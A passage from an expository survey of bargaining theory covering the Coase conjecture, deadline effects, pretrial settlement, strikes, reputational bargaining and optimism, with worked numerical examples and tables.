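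When the next offer is only a moment away, Bob loses almost nothing by waiting, so he will pay barely more than the next price, and the same is true at each later price. Ann would like to lower her price slowly, but after each refusal she gains by cutting it again without delay. Bob foresees these cuts, so he refuses to pay a high price at the start.

The collapse requires many offers and patient players. In a calculation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a seller with 200 rounds and a discount factor of 0.99 opens at 0.115 and earns 0.058. She could earn 0.25 by committing to a price of 0.50.

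The conjecture is most secure when even the lowest possible value is above the seller's cost. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) explains that trade then happens almost immediately, and the seller's profit approaches that lowest value. If the lowest value equals her cost, as in Ann's case, she loses nothing by postponing a sale to the lowest-value buyer. This allows equilibria in which she protects a reputation for keeping her price up. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) cites a 1989 result of Ausubel and Deneckere that such a seller's payoff can be anything from zero to the monopoly profit. These equilibria require a game with no last round.

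Private information alone therefore does not guarantee long negotiations. In the equilibrium Coase had in mind, Ann loses nearly all her profit because she does not know Bob's value, but she still sells with little delay.

### Frequent offers before a deadline

In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013), William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz added a deadline to this problem. Ann can change her price as often as she likes until time T. Both players discount at rate r, so a payoff at time t is worth e^(−rt) times the same payoff at the start. If the deadline passes without a sale, Ann gets αv and Bob gets βv. These disagreement payoffs add up to less than v, so a deal is always worth making.

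Take α = β = 1/4 and rT = 0.1, which means that waiting until the deadline destroys about 10% of a payoff's value. Backward induction starts with the last offer. Suppose that buyers with values above k have already bought. Ann's final price p is an ultimatum, and Bob accepts it if v − p is at least βv. Let q be the lowest value at which he accepts, so that p = (1 − β)q. Ann chooses q to maximize

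(1 − β)q(k − q) + αq²/2.

The first part is her revenue from sales, and the second is what she gets when Bob refuses. Her best choice is q = k(1 − β)/(2(1 − β) − α), or 0.60k here. Her final price is 0.45k, and the 40% of remaining buyers with the highest values accept it.

Before the deadline, Ann can always ask for so much that nobody buys, and then make this final offer. She therefore earns at least what waiting would give her. With very frequent offers, she cannot earn more. If selling to the next buyer in line paid better than keeping him until the deadline, she would want to sell to him immediately, then to the next, and would cut her price as fast as she could. Buyers would foresee this and refuse the current price. In equilibrium, the price at time t must equal the present value of what the same buyer would pay at the deadline:

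P = 0.45k·e^(−r(T − t)).

At the start k is 1, so Ann asks for 0.41. Her expected payoff is 0.204, the same as if she waited until the deadline to make a single offer.

Because Ann earns the same at any speed, what Bob would gain by waiting determines how quickly the price falls. A buyer with value k gives up interest on his gain, k − P, if he waits. He is indifferent about waiting a moment longer only if the price falls at the rate r(k − P). If it fell faster, he would hold out for the next cut. If it fell more slowly, he and buyers with slightly lower values would all buy at once. Combining this condition with the price formula gives the highest value still in the market at the deadline:

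k = exp(−(e^(rT) − 1)/0.45) = 0.79.

Before the deadline, the price falls from 0.41 to 0.36 and 21% of buyers accept. Another 32% accept at the deadline, and the remaining 47% never buy.

The consequences of refusing the price change at the deadline, even though the price itself does not drop suddenly. Just before the deadline, a buyer with a value of 0.60 refuses 0.36 because the price is falling fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. At the deadline no more cuts will come, so he accepts a gain of 0.24 rather than refuse and get 0.15. Every remaining buyer with a value above 0.47 faces a similar choice and also accepts, which produces the deadline effect.

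Only Ann makes offers in the model. Ausubel and colleagues explain that if the informed side can also make offers, many outcomes become possible, because the other side might interpret an unexpected offer as a sign of eagerness. The exact percentages therefore apply better to a market where a seller posts prices than to open haggling.

### What a costlier failure does

If α = β = 0, a failed negotiation leaves both players with nothing. By the same formulas, Ann first demands 0.45 and then lowers her demand to 0.41. About 19% of buyers accept before the deadline, 41% accept at it and 41% never buy. So when failure leaves the players with less, the chance of a deal rises from 53% to 59%, and the share of deals made at the deadline rises from 60% to 68%.

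Fuchs and Skrzypacz report both effects. In the uniform case, changing the two disagreement payoffs one at a time shows what causes each effect. rT is 0.1 throughout the table.

| Ann's α | Bob's β | Price, start to end | Buy before the deadline | Buy at the deadline | Never buy | Part of deals struck at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.41 to 0.36 | 20.8% | 31.7% | 47.5% | 60% |
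| 0 | 1/4 | 0.34 to 0.28 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 61% |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.52 to 0.48 | 16.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% | 68% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 to 0.41 | 19.0% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 68% |

The extra deals occur because Ann gets nothing if bargaining fails. This makes her less willing to risk failure, so she sets her last price at a level that half of the remaining buyers will accept. Deals are concentrated at the deadline mostly because Bob also gets nothing from failure. Ann can therefore charge more at the deadline, and hence earlier too, so fewer buyers accept early. Making failure worse for Bob alone does not bring more deals in these examples, and when Ann already gets nothing, it brings slightly fewer.

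Ann earns more when failure leaves both of them with nothing (0.226 instead of 0.204), because Bob's weaker position helps her more than losing her own disagreement payoff hurts her.

The case with zero disagreement payoffs is also close to the two-offer game at the start of the section, where δ = 0.9 meant nearly the same loss from waiting. In that game, the price fell from 0.47 to 0.42, and Ann earned 0.233. Being able to change the price continuously lowers her payoff only a little further, because she can still rely on the final offer.

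### A longer horizon

The deadline protects Ann only if it is close. When it is far away, her final offer is worth little today. Her price before the deadline cannot exceed the present value of that offer, so she opens low. The next table shows how the outcome changes with rT when α = β = 1/4. "Value lost" compares the players' combined payoff with what they would get if Bob bought immediately whatever his value. The last column gives the same loss when α = β = 0.4, so that the players lose fairly little by failing to agree.

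| rT | Opening price | Chance of a deal | Value lost | Value lost if α = β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 40% | 18.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 53% | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 68% | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 86% | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.17 | 99% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

A longer horizon lowers the opening price and makes a deal more likely, but it does not always make the outcome more efficient. More time lets the price fall far enough for low-value buyers to accept, but it also delays many of the deals that a single immediate offer would have produced. When failing to agree does little harm, the loss from delay can exceed the gain from the extra deals. With α = β = 0.4, the loss rises from 11% to 15% as rT goes from 0 to 0.25, then falls. At very long horizons, Ann's price is low from the start, most buyers accept quickly, and the outcome approaches Coase's prediction.

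Fuchs and Skrzypacz also find that lower payoffs after the deadline can improve efficiency when the deadline is neither very near nor very far. For example, suppose Bob gets nothing if they fail to agree, and Ann's disagreement payoff falls from v/4 to zero. With rT = 0.5, the loss drops from 17% to 15% because Ann lowers her prices and sells sooner. With rT = 0, there is no delay to reduce, and the loss rises from 24.5% to 25%.

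Ann and Bob could in principle avoid all of this waste, since Bob would accept a price of zero on the first day, but Ann has no reason to offer it. If Ann's value were also private and might be higher than Bob's, no voluntary bargaining procedure could capture every gain from trade without an outside subsidy, according to a theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that Ausubel and colleagues recount. When both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure loses 16% of the possible gains.

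### Pretrial demands that rise

A plaintiff who does not know the strength of the defendant's case has much the same problem as Ann, but her demands can rise as the deadline approaches. *The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation* (Spier, 1992) analyzes bargaining between an informed and an uninformed party who go to court if they fail to agree. In the model, many of the settlements come just before the trial, and many cases still reach court. Both results hold even when the parties can make offers extremely often.

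*The Timing of Out-of-Court Settlements Revisited* (Zhou 2010) adapts the model to injury claims and gives explicit formulas. The plaintiff makes a demand in each of several rounds. Only the defendant knows the probability that he will lose at trial. The plaintiff pays a cost for each round the dispute continues and a further cost if it goes to trial.

Her demands rise because a defendant who waits only delays his payment, whereas Bob also goes without the painting, which is a greater loss if he values it highly. A defendant therefore compares demands only by their present value, whatever his chance of losing. If the next demand were lower in present value, no defendant would accept the current one. If it were higher, any defendant willing to accept it would have settled already. The demands that defendants accept in different rounds must therefore have the same present value, so each is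 1/δ times the one before.

Suppose the damages are $100,000 and the defendant's chance of losing is equally likely to lie anywhere from 40% to 80%. Each round costs the plaintiff $2,000, the trial costs her another $25,000, and δ is 0.95. With four rounds before the trial and no interest added to the award, Zhou's formulas give these results:

| Round | Plaintiff's demand | Share of all cases that settle |
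|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39,400 | 5.8% |
| 2 | $41,500 | 5.5% |
| 3 | $43,600 | 5.3% |
| 4 | $45,900 | 62.5% |
| Trial | none | 20.9% |

The share of cases that settle in each round depends on how much the plaintiff would lose if the defendant refused her demand. In the first three rounds, a refusal costs her $2,000 plus some delay, so she has little reason to moderate her demand. In the last round, it costs her $25,000. If the trial cost only $10,000, 25% of cases would settle in the last round instead of 62.5%. If the early rounds cost her nothing, no case would settle before the last one. With a cost per round, the settlement share declines slowly and then jumps, which is the "U-shaped" pattern that Spier describes.

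The defendants who are most likely to lose settle first in this model, as in Ann's case, but for a weaker reason. All defendants are indifferent between settling early and late, and Zhou follows Spier in selecting equilibria with that order. A defendant with a strong case would like to prove it and settle for a small sum at the start. But defendants with weak cases would make the same claim, so he can show his strength only by letting the costly dispute go on.

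A distant trial date makes early settlement more likely here, because the plaintiff faces more rounds of expense before she can make her last demand. This agrees with Zhou's Texas insurance data, in which cases settled faster where courts were slower.

### Strikes without a final day

A strike usually has no date after which a deal is impossible, but it may become much more expensive after some point, for example when the company has sold the goods in its warehouse and starts to lose customers. The Coase conjecture implies that if a union does not know how profitable the firm is but can revise its wage demand very frequently, private information alone does not explain a long strike. Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, used this rise in cost to address that problem.

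Hart showed that substantial strikes are possible if there is a short but not negligible delay between offers and the firm's profitability may decline after the strike has lasted a certain time. The delay limits how quickly the union can lower its demand. The possible decline gives the union a reason not to accept a low offer beforehand, since a firm that is about to suffer larger losses will soon be willing to pay more.

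This differs from Ann's deadline because the talks continue after the firm's losses speed up. The union can never make an ultimatum, and a firm that refuses today can still accept a lower wage next week, though it will have lost more by then. Faster losses put pressure on the firm to settle but don't force it to give a final answer on a particular day. They can therefore explain why a strike lasts without implying that a large share of firms settles at the same moment.

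Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats*, studied disputes whose costs change as inventories or strike funds run out, the firm hires replacements, and strikers find temporary work. If the dispute will become more costly in the long run, fewer firms settle early and the dispute lasts longer. The union's wage demand falls more slowly and may even rise, since a union that expects the firm's warehouse to be empty in week six has little reason to make a large concession in week two. The final wage depends mostly on the later costs, much as Ann's early prices depend on what she could charge at the deadline.

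## Holding out to look stubborn

In the painting example, Ann did not know how much Bob would pay. Bargainers may also be unsure whether the other side will ever back down. Some people may be committed types, who never accept less than a fixed demand, no matter how much they lose by holding out. Everyone else is flexible and cares only about getting a large share soon.

Suppose Ann might be committed to demanding 0.60 of the surplus, while Bob is known to be flexible. He would like to wait for an offer better than 0.40. But the longer she holds out, the more likely it seems that she is committed, so there is some latest date by which he will give in. Shortly before that date, a flexible Ann would not settle for much less than 0.60, because she could get 0.60 by waiting a little longer. Bob therefore gains almost nothing from the last stretch of waiting and gives in before it. The same reasoning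 applies to each earlier date, back to the start. If offers are frequent, Bob accepts 0.40 almost immediately, even if Ann is very unlikely to be committed. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, credit this result to Roger Myerson, who in 1991 adapted the Coase conjecture by replacing the low-value buyer with a possibly committed bargainer.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied what happens when either side might be committed. A committed type would never soften its demand, so if Ann softens hers, Bob learns that she is flexible. She is then in the position Bob was in above, and can expect little more than he is already offering. A small concession therefore leaves her about as badly off as accepting his terms. Levin (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, writes that revealing that one is flexible "basically means admitting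 defeat". Each side does best to repeat its opening demand until it is ready to give in completely, so the talks become a contest of waiting.

Flexible people cannot avoid the contest by all giving in at the start. If they did, anyone who stayed silent would look committed, and the other side would yield. A flexible Ann would then gain by staying silent.

### How fast people give in

Suppose Ann and Bob each demand the same share α, which is more than one half. Each is committed with probability z, and both discount the future at rate r. With r = 0.1, a payoff loses about 10% of its value per unit of time, similar to the loss per round with δ = 0.9.

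Ann can take 1 − α now by giving in. If she waits, she loses interest on that amount at the rate r(1 − α). But Bob may give in first, and then she gets α instead, a gain of 2α − 1. Write λ for the rate at which Bob gives in. Ann is indifferent between waiting and giving in when

λ(2α − 1) = r(1 − α), which gives λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1).

In equilibrium, both sides give in at this rate. If Bob gave in faster, Ann would always prefer to wait a little longer, and if he gave in more slowly, she would not wait at all.

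With r = 0.1, the rate is 0.2 per unit of time when both demand 0.60, and about 0.033 when both demand 0.80. Larger demands slow the contest because the winner gains more and each side loses less by waiting, since the opponent is offering less to begin with. A small chance of winning is then enough to keep someone waiting.

Ann's silence gradually convinces Bob that she is committed, because a flexible Ann might have given in by now. The probability that she has not given in by time t is e^(−λt), so by Bayes' rule he believes that she is committed with probability

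z(t) = z·e^(λt).

With z = 0.05 and demands of 0.60, this belief rises to 14% after 5 units of time and 37% after 10. It reaches 100% at time ln(1/z)/λ, or about 15. By then every flexible bargainer has given in, so any two people still bargaining are both committed and will never agree.

Ann and Bob must at the same moment each become sure that the other is stubborn. If Bob became sure about Ann first, a flexible Bob would give in at that point. Ann would then wait for this instead of giving in shortly beforehand, which would break the steady pace.

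The table uses r = 0.1 and z = 0.05.

| Both demand | Rate at which each gives in | Half of all talks are over by | Certainty at | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.200 | 1.7 | 15 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.075 | 4.6 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.033 | 10.4 | 90 | 60% |

Nearly all of the loss comes from delay, since only one pair in 400 consists of two committed types. A flexible bargainer expects 1 − α from the contest, the same as from giving in at the start, whatever the value of z. The loss therefore does not shrink as committed types become rarer, as long as both sides are stuck with the same excessive demand.

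### Why moderate demands win

If the two sides make different demands, one of them usually gives in more often at the very start. Suppose that Ann demands 0.60 and Bob demands 0.80. While they wait, Bob forgoes interest on the 0.40 that Ann is offering him, and Ann forgoes interest on only 0.20. To keep Bob indifferent, Ann must give in twice as fast as he does, at 0.10 per unit of time against his 0.05. Her holding out is therefore stronger evidence of stubbornness than his. With z = 0.05 for both, Bob would become sure that Ann is stubborn after 30 units of time, but she would need 60 to become sure about him.

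Both reputations must reach certainty at the same time, so Bob makes up the difference by giving in immediately with probability 1 − √0.05, or 78%. If he does not give in, Ann should think it more likely that he is committed, and the two then wait on equal terms. Ann's average payoff is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.40.

With z = 0.001, Bob gives in immediately 97% of the time. When committed types are very rare, the side that would lose the race almost always yields at once, so a flexible bargainer wants to imitate a type with a moderate demand. If there are committed types for nearly every demand, the division approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂) for player 1 and r₁/(r₁ + r₂) for player 2, and delay disappears. Rubinstein's game gives the same division when rounds are very short. Wolitzky (2024) points out in the lecture *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* that in this model, the division holds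 even if one side makes offers a hundred times as often as the other.

### Adding a deadline

In this account, the chance that a continuing negotiation ends in the next moment stays constant, so more deals come early than late and there is no rush of late agreements. Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016) added a deadline that arrives at an uncertain time. According to Brown University, he became interested in the problem in 2011, when the US Congress agreed to raise the debt ceiling just in time to avoid a default.

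With a deadline, waiting costs a bargainer interest and also risks the whole deal. Let h be the rate at which the deadline is likely to arrive, given that it has not arrived yet. If missing it leaves both sides with nothing, r + h takes the place of r in the earlier formula:

λ = (r + h)(1 − α)/(2α − 1).

Suppose that Ann and Bob have a month to talk and that there is no interest. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment on the last day. Until then h is zero, so they lose nothing by waiting and neither gives in. On the last day, h climbs as the remaining hours run out. If both demand 0.60, each gives in at twice the rate at which the deadline arrives, so the next event is Ann giving in with probability 2/5, Bob giving in with probability 2/5, and the deadline with probability 1/5. About 80% of pairs therefore settle on the last day and 20% never settle. If both demand 0.80, 60%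 never settle.

These percentages match the "value lost" column of the table, but with a deadline the loss comes from failed talks instead of delay. In this example, the length of the uncertain period doesn't affect how many pairs fail. If the deadline were certain to fall within a particular hour, just as many would fail, and all the deals would come in that hour.

If Ann and Bob knew the deadline exactly and could sign a deal instantly, they would lose nothing by waiting until the final moment, when both would have to decide simultaneously whether to give in. Suppose that they demand 0.60 each and split the surplus equally if both give in. In the symmetric equilibrium, each gives in 80% of the time, and only 4% of pairs fail to agree. Uncertainty about the deadline spreads concessions over the last day and, in this case, makes failure five times as likely.

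Even when the deadline is known, agreeing later increases the risk of losing the deal if the time needed to complete it is uncertain, just as it does when the deadline is uncertain. Fanning's *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* (2016) gives the example of transfer deadline day in professional sports, when two teams may agree on a player's transfer before midnight but fail to finish the paperwork in time. Without discounting, the models of the two cases are formally identical.

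Deals at the start of the talks come from unequal demands. If Ann demands 0.60 and Bob demands 0.80, Bob is still behind in the race and yields immediately as often as before. The next table shows the outcome for every pair of demands in the one-month example.

| Chance that each is committed | Settle at the start | Settle in between | Settle on the last day | Never settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
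| 5% | 77.6% | 0% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 90.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 0% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

With interest, a few pairs would also settle in between. This pattern of early deals, a lull and then a rush is Fanning's main prediction about timing. Unlike the seller's falling price in the previous section, it can arise even when each side knows what the deal is worth to the other.

The table also shows that the rush at the end can be very small. When one side's demand is clearly more moderate, most people on the other side yield at the start, and more of them do so as committed types become rarer. The rush is largest when the two sides are evenly matched and both ask for too much.

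### Division when committed types are rare

Fanning also worked out how much each side gets as the chance of commitment approaches zero. The split depends on whether committed types can change their demands over time.

If committed types always make the same demand, the division approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If both sides care only about the average amount they receive, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, as in the game with a small risk of breakdown. Patience does not matter because, when committed types are very rare, silence takes a long time to become convincing. The race is therefore decided close to the deadline, where the risk of losing the deal matters much more than interest. At that stage, the side asking for less above its own disagreement payoff wins.

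If committed types can follow a schedule of changing demands, the division instead approaches the solution of an alternating-offers game with the same deadline. Suppose that Ann discounts at 5% a year and Bob at 10%, and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. Without a deadline, Ann would get 0.67. If the deadline falls in a narrow window, the alternating-offers solution gives her 0.51 with one year left, 0.59 with ten years left and 0.65 with thirty years left. She can demand 0.59 with ten years left and still win the race because her schedule lowers her demand towards one half as the deadline approaches. If she insisted on 0.59 throughout, she would be the greedier side at the end.

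Fanning and Wolitzky see no obvious reason to assume that stubborn people never change their demands, which favors the second result. For most negotiations, the choice between the two results hardly matters, because little interest accrues in a few weeks or months, and Ann then gets about half under either one.

### Ultimatums during the contest

A deadline threatens both sides equally, but sometimes one side can force a decision. A patent holder can threaten to sue, and a baseball player can ask for salary arbitration. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) adds such threats to Abreu and Gul's contest. A committed bargainer now has a justified claim and a flexible one does not, so the committed bargainer is more likely to get a favorable ruling.

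Suppose only Ann can issue an ultimatum. If her claim is justified, chances to issue one arrive at random and she takes the first. If her claim is unjustified, she can bluff at any time. Once she issues an ultimatum, Bob must accept her demand or let the court decide. In equilibrium, an Ann with an unjustified claim bluffs at an increasing rate for a while. She stops bluffing once Bob is likely enough to have a justified claim himself, because he would then probably let the court decide. The two sides otherwise give in at the same rates as before.

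When Ann can issue an ultimatum, Bob can count her silence against her, because she might have issued one by now if her claim were good. Ekmekci and Zhang find that if her claim is unjustified, having this option helps her only when her initial reputation is neither very low nor very high, and in some cases never helps her.

When justified claims are very rare and many different demands are possible, the option to issue an ultimatum never helps Ann. If opportunities to issue one arrive at a rate below her discount rate, she gets the same share as in Abreu and Gul's model. If they arrive at a higher rate, that rate replaces her discount rate in the formula for her share. For example, with both parties' discount rates at 0.1, Ann would get one half without ultimatums. If a justified Ann could issue ultimatums at a rate of 0.3, an unjustified Ann would get 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or one quarter. California,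 Illinois and Texas bar lawyers from threatening disciplinary or criminal action to gain an advantage in settlement talks, mainly because people think such threats unfairly benefit whoever makes them. The model implies that being able to make such a threat can weaken a party, although the threat may still benefit whoever makes it.

The power to end the talks is more useful when stubborn people would use it to enforce their demands. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015) considers negotiators who can build a reputation for walking out unless they get their way. If one side can set its own deadline like this, the deal becomes efficient and that side gains bargaining power.

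### One reputation in two disputes

Governments, large companies and debtors often negotiate with several parties at once, and each party can see how the others are treated. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central player, such as a company, that bargains with two unions at the same time. The company is either committed in both disputes or flexible in both. If it gives in to one union, the other learns that it is flexible, so the company gives in to both at once.

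If the company is at least as likely to be committed as either union, each dispute goes as it would on its own. But if one union has the strongest reputation of the three, it can wait at first while the company and the weaker union continue their contest. Holding out delays the company's settlement with both unions, although only the weaker one might give in. For the company to keep holding out, the weaker union must therefore give in faster than usual, and twice as fast if the two disputes are equally large.

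This helps the weaker union, because a faster pace makes its silence more convincing. It has to yield less often at the start, and the company may have to yield instead. The company never does better than in two separate disputes and sometimes does worse, while the stronger union loses. The weaker union gains most when the company has more at stake with the stronger one. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest this could explain why small creditors who hold out in a government debt restructuring sometimes get very good terms. The company's disadvantage remains even when committed types are vanishingly rare, as long as the relative strength of the three reputations stays the same.

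### Does the theory depend on irrational people?

One objection is that these models explain stubborn behavior by assuming that some people are stubborn. Abreu and Gul reply that Rubinstein's theory also derives the whole division from a minor feature, the slight cost of waiting for the next offer. They add that a small initial chance that someone is irrational can grow large during the talks, as Ann's silence shows.

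The arithmetic supports them on this point, because the length of the contest depends on the logarithm of z, the share of committed types. When both sides demand 0.60, reducing z from 5% to 0.1% lengthens the contest only from 15 to 35 units of time. Wolitzky gets a similar result without assuming that the two sides predict each other's strategies correctly. If a bargainer has a chance z of becoming committed to an announced series of demands, she can secure 1/(1 − ln z) of the surplus, as long as the other side responds sensibly to some belief about her. With z = 0.001, that is 13%. She starts by demanding that share and raises her demand over time to make up for the delay.

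But a very small share of committed types is enough mainly for the results about division, and generally not for the deadline effect, which almost disappears in the bottom row of the one-month table. Many deals come late only if committed types are fairly common or neither side can choose a more moderate demand.

Delay also depends on how players become committed. In a 1999 model by Kambe that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, everyone starts out flexible but may become stuck with a demand after making it. The two sides then make compatible demands and agree immediately, even if getting stuck is quite likely. Outside options can also remove the delay. Suppose both committed types demand 0.80, and each side can leave the talks for 0.30. Anyone convinced that the other side was committed would leave rather than accept 0.20, so nobody gains by looking committed. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel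 showed in 2002 that flexible players then settle at once on Rubinstein's division.

There is some evidence that committed types exist. In the reverse ultimatum game, some proposers ended the talks rather than raise an offer of 13 of the 25 tokens. But they were insisting on roughly half, and two people who both insist on half have no conflict. Conflict is more likely when there are two plausible ideas of a fair split. Fanning and Wolitzky cite a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, in which pairs divided the chances of winning a prize that was worth three times as much to one of them. Agreements clustered at equal chances and at equal expected winnings, which gave the person with the smaller prize a 75% chance. Many pairs agreed close to the deadline, and some never agreed. When the prizes were equal, pairs always split the chances equally.

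People also imitate stubborn opponents when they know some exist. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had participants bargain with either another person or a computer that never changed its demand, without telling them which. People made the same demand as the computer more often than a control group with no computers did. But many still asked for an equal split, and the contests lasted longer than the theory predicts.

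The theory is least convincing on how negotiations end. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, neither side makes a small concession, and one side eventually accepts the other's opening terms in full. Wolitzky calls this prediction "counterfactual". Union contract talks rarely end with one side giving in completely, and buyers and sellers on eBay often offer to split the difference.

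## Optimism about the final round

Abreu and Gul's bargainers hold out because neither knows whether the other will ever give in. Two people with no private information can also turn down every early deal if each expects to have the stronger position at the end. Suppose that either Ann or Bob will make an ultimatum in the last round, and each is certain of being the one to make it. Both then expect to get the whole surplus. With δ = 0.9, each wants at least 0.90 to settle one round earlier, but they have only 1 to share. They therefore wait until the last round, when one of them gets nothing.

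This explanation of strikes and lawsuits goes back at least to the economist John Hicks in 1932. Later work showed that it holds under narrower conditions than most people had assumed.

### How much optimism it takes

Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, studied a version of Ståhl's game in which chance decides who makes each offer and the players disagree about the odds. Let p₁ be the probability that Ann gives to making a particular offer herself, and p₂ the probability that Bob gives to making it himself. Their optimism is

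y = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If they agree about the odds, y is zero. If each thinks they have a 70% chance of making the offer, y is 0.4, the gap between Ann's estimate of her own chance (70%) and Bob's estimate of it (30%). Bargaining power in this model is the chance of making the offer. A later survey, *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010), treats that chance as a stand-in for whatever makes a party strong at a given moment.

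Suppose that n rounds remain before the last one. Whoever makes the offer in the last round takes everything, so Ann can refuse all offers until then and expect p₁, which is worth δ^n·p₁ today. Bob can do the same and expects δ^n·p₂. A deal today must give each of them at least that much, or δ^n(1 + y) in total. No division of 1 can do so if δ^n(1 + y) is more than 1, that is, if

y > (1 − δ^n)/δ^n.

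The right-hand side is the share of the surplus that waiting destroys, divided by the share that remains. This ratio falls as the last round approaches, so if the condition holds now, it will hold in every later round before the last, and the players will refuse every offer until the last round.

Take δ = 0.95 and let Ann and Bob each be 70% sure of making the offer in every round, including the last.

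| Rounds before the last | What both expect from refusing, added up | Value of making the offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | settle |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.00 | wait |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.00 | wait |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.00 | wait |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.02 | settle |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | settle |
| Very many | 0.96 | 0.04 | settle |

With six rounds to go before the last, each expects 0.515 from waiting, so even an equal split would satisfy neither. They wait and lose 26% of the surplus. If the draw is in fact fair, each ends up with 0.37 on average. With seven rounds to go, each expects only 0.489 from waiting, so whoever makes the offer can give the other 0.489 and keep 0.511, and they settle at once.

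### Why lasting optimism is not enough

If the game has 50 rounds and Ann and Bob are overconfident about every one, they still settle in the first. Being optimistic about more rounds does not make them take longer to settle, because optimism about making an offer matters only as much as the offer is worth.

Let S be the sum of what the two players expect at the start of the next round. Refusing today's offer is then worth δS to them in total. If δS is at most 1, they settle, and the proposer gains 1 − δS on top of the value of waiting. Each overestimates the chance of getting that gain, so at the start of today's round their expectations add up to

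1 + y(1 − δS).

In the last round nobody can wait any longer, so δS is zero, the offer is worth 1, and the bargainers' optimism inflates their joint expectations by its full amount. Seven rounds earlier the offer is worth 0.02, so the same optimism inflates those expectations by less than 0.01.

This extends to all earlier rounds. In the latest round in which the players would settle before the deadlock, S lies between 1 and 1/δ, so the gain from proposing is at most 1 − δ. Since y cannot exceed 1, the players' expectations in that round add up to between 1 and 2 − δ, and 2 − δ is never more than 1/δ. The players would therefore settle one round earlier too, and by the same argument in every round back to the first. Yildiz calls this the immediate agreement theorem. The deadlock before the deadline can destroy at most half of the surplus, because the players would rather settle than begin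 a longer wait.

The theorem requires that the players' optimism last and that they not revise it much during the talks. If both players expect to lose their power after some date, that date acts as a deadline and they may wait for it. Yildiz showed in 2004 that learning gives them another reason to wait, because a player who thinks he is strong also expects events to prove it to the other side.

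Suppose that there is no deadline, δ is 0.99, and each player starts out as confident as if he had watched ten earlier offers and made seven of them himself. Both update their estimates as they see who makes the offers. In Yildiz's model, they settle in the eighth round, when another round would change their minds too little to be worth the wait. They lose about 7% of the surplus by delaying. With other numbers, the loss can reach about 17%.

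The theorem also applies only to two parties. If three or more must all consent, y can exceed 1. Ali (2006) found that periods when the parties can settle may then alternate with periods when they can't, although these delays shrink to nothing as offers become more frequent.

### Bargaining power that lasts

The deadline result also has a weakness. The 2003 model picks a proposer at random in each round, so a player's strength now doesn't predict their strength in the next round. If nobody knows exactly which round is the last and offers come quickly, each offer decides only who gets the small amount that one more moment of delay would destroy. No offer is then worth much, and the wait disappears. Many real deadlines are uncertain in this way. For example, the US Treasury cannot predict exactly when it will reach the legal limit on its debt.

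Simsek and Yildiz (2016) solved this problem in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* by assuming that bargaining power lasts. Each side has a known share of the power, which changes only when something important happens, such as a scandal or an election. Both sides agree on who is stronger today, but each expects the next event to increase its own share. They can therefore disagree much more about next year than about next week, when power will probably be the same.

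What a player expects from the talks is a weighted average of current power and long-run prospects. Simsek and Yildiz call the weight on current power "congruence". If r is the discount rate, events arrive at rate λ, and neither rate changes, this weight is

K = ρ/(ρ + 1 + y), where ρ = r/λ.

As in Fanning's model, an uncertain deadline adds its rate of arrival to r. Suppose interest is 5% a year, an important event occurs once a year on average, and y is 0.4. Without a deadline, K is 0.03, so current power hardly affects the division. If a deadline arrives after a day on average, K is 0.996, and the division follows current power almost exactly. Each side expects to be stronger by the deadline, so each prefers to wait.

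Simsek and Yildiz's formulas imply that Ann and Bob would refuse every deal for up to 6.7 years before the deadline became imminent, and would lose as much as 28% of the surplus. The wait is so long because it costs them only interest. They would wait at most three years if the deadline, once possible, took a year on average to arrive, and not at all if it took ten. A vaguer deadline therefore reduces the delay and also makes the stronger side compromise more.

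### Elections that work like deadlines

An election can delay negotiations in the same way, even though they can continue afterwards. Either side may win power, and the winner usually keeps it for years. Suppose that two parties are dividing a dollar, and each expects to get 75 cents if they wait until after the next election, because it expects to hold three quarters of the bargaining power then. If a dollar received after the election is worth more than 67 cents today, each party values waiting at more than 50 cents, so no deal today can satisfy both. A union and an employer may put off wage talks for a similar reason while the legislature is debating a new labour law.

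With regular elections, a party's power is worth most just after it wins. A simple case of Simsek and Yildiz's model shows why. Elections take place every four years, the winner holds all the bargaining power until the next one, and each party is always 70% sure of winning. Each year of delay reduces the deal's value to both parties by about 18%.

| Time since the election | Winner's share of a deal |
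|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 1 year | 67% |
| 2 years | 60% |
| 3 years | 51% |
| Last 10 months before the next election | no deal |

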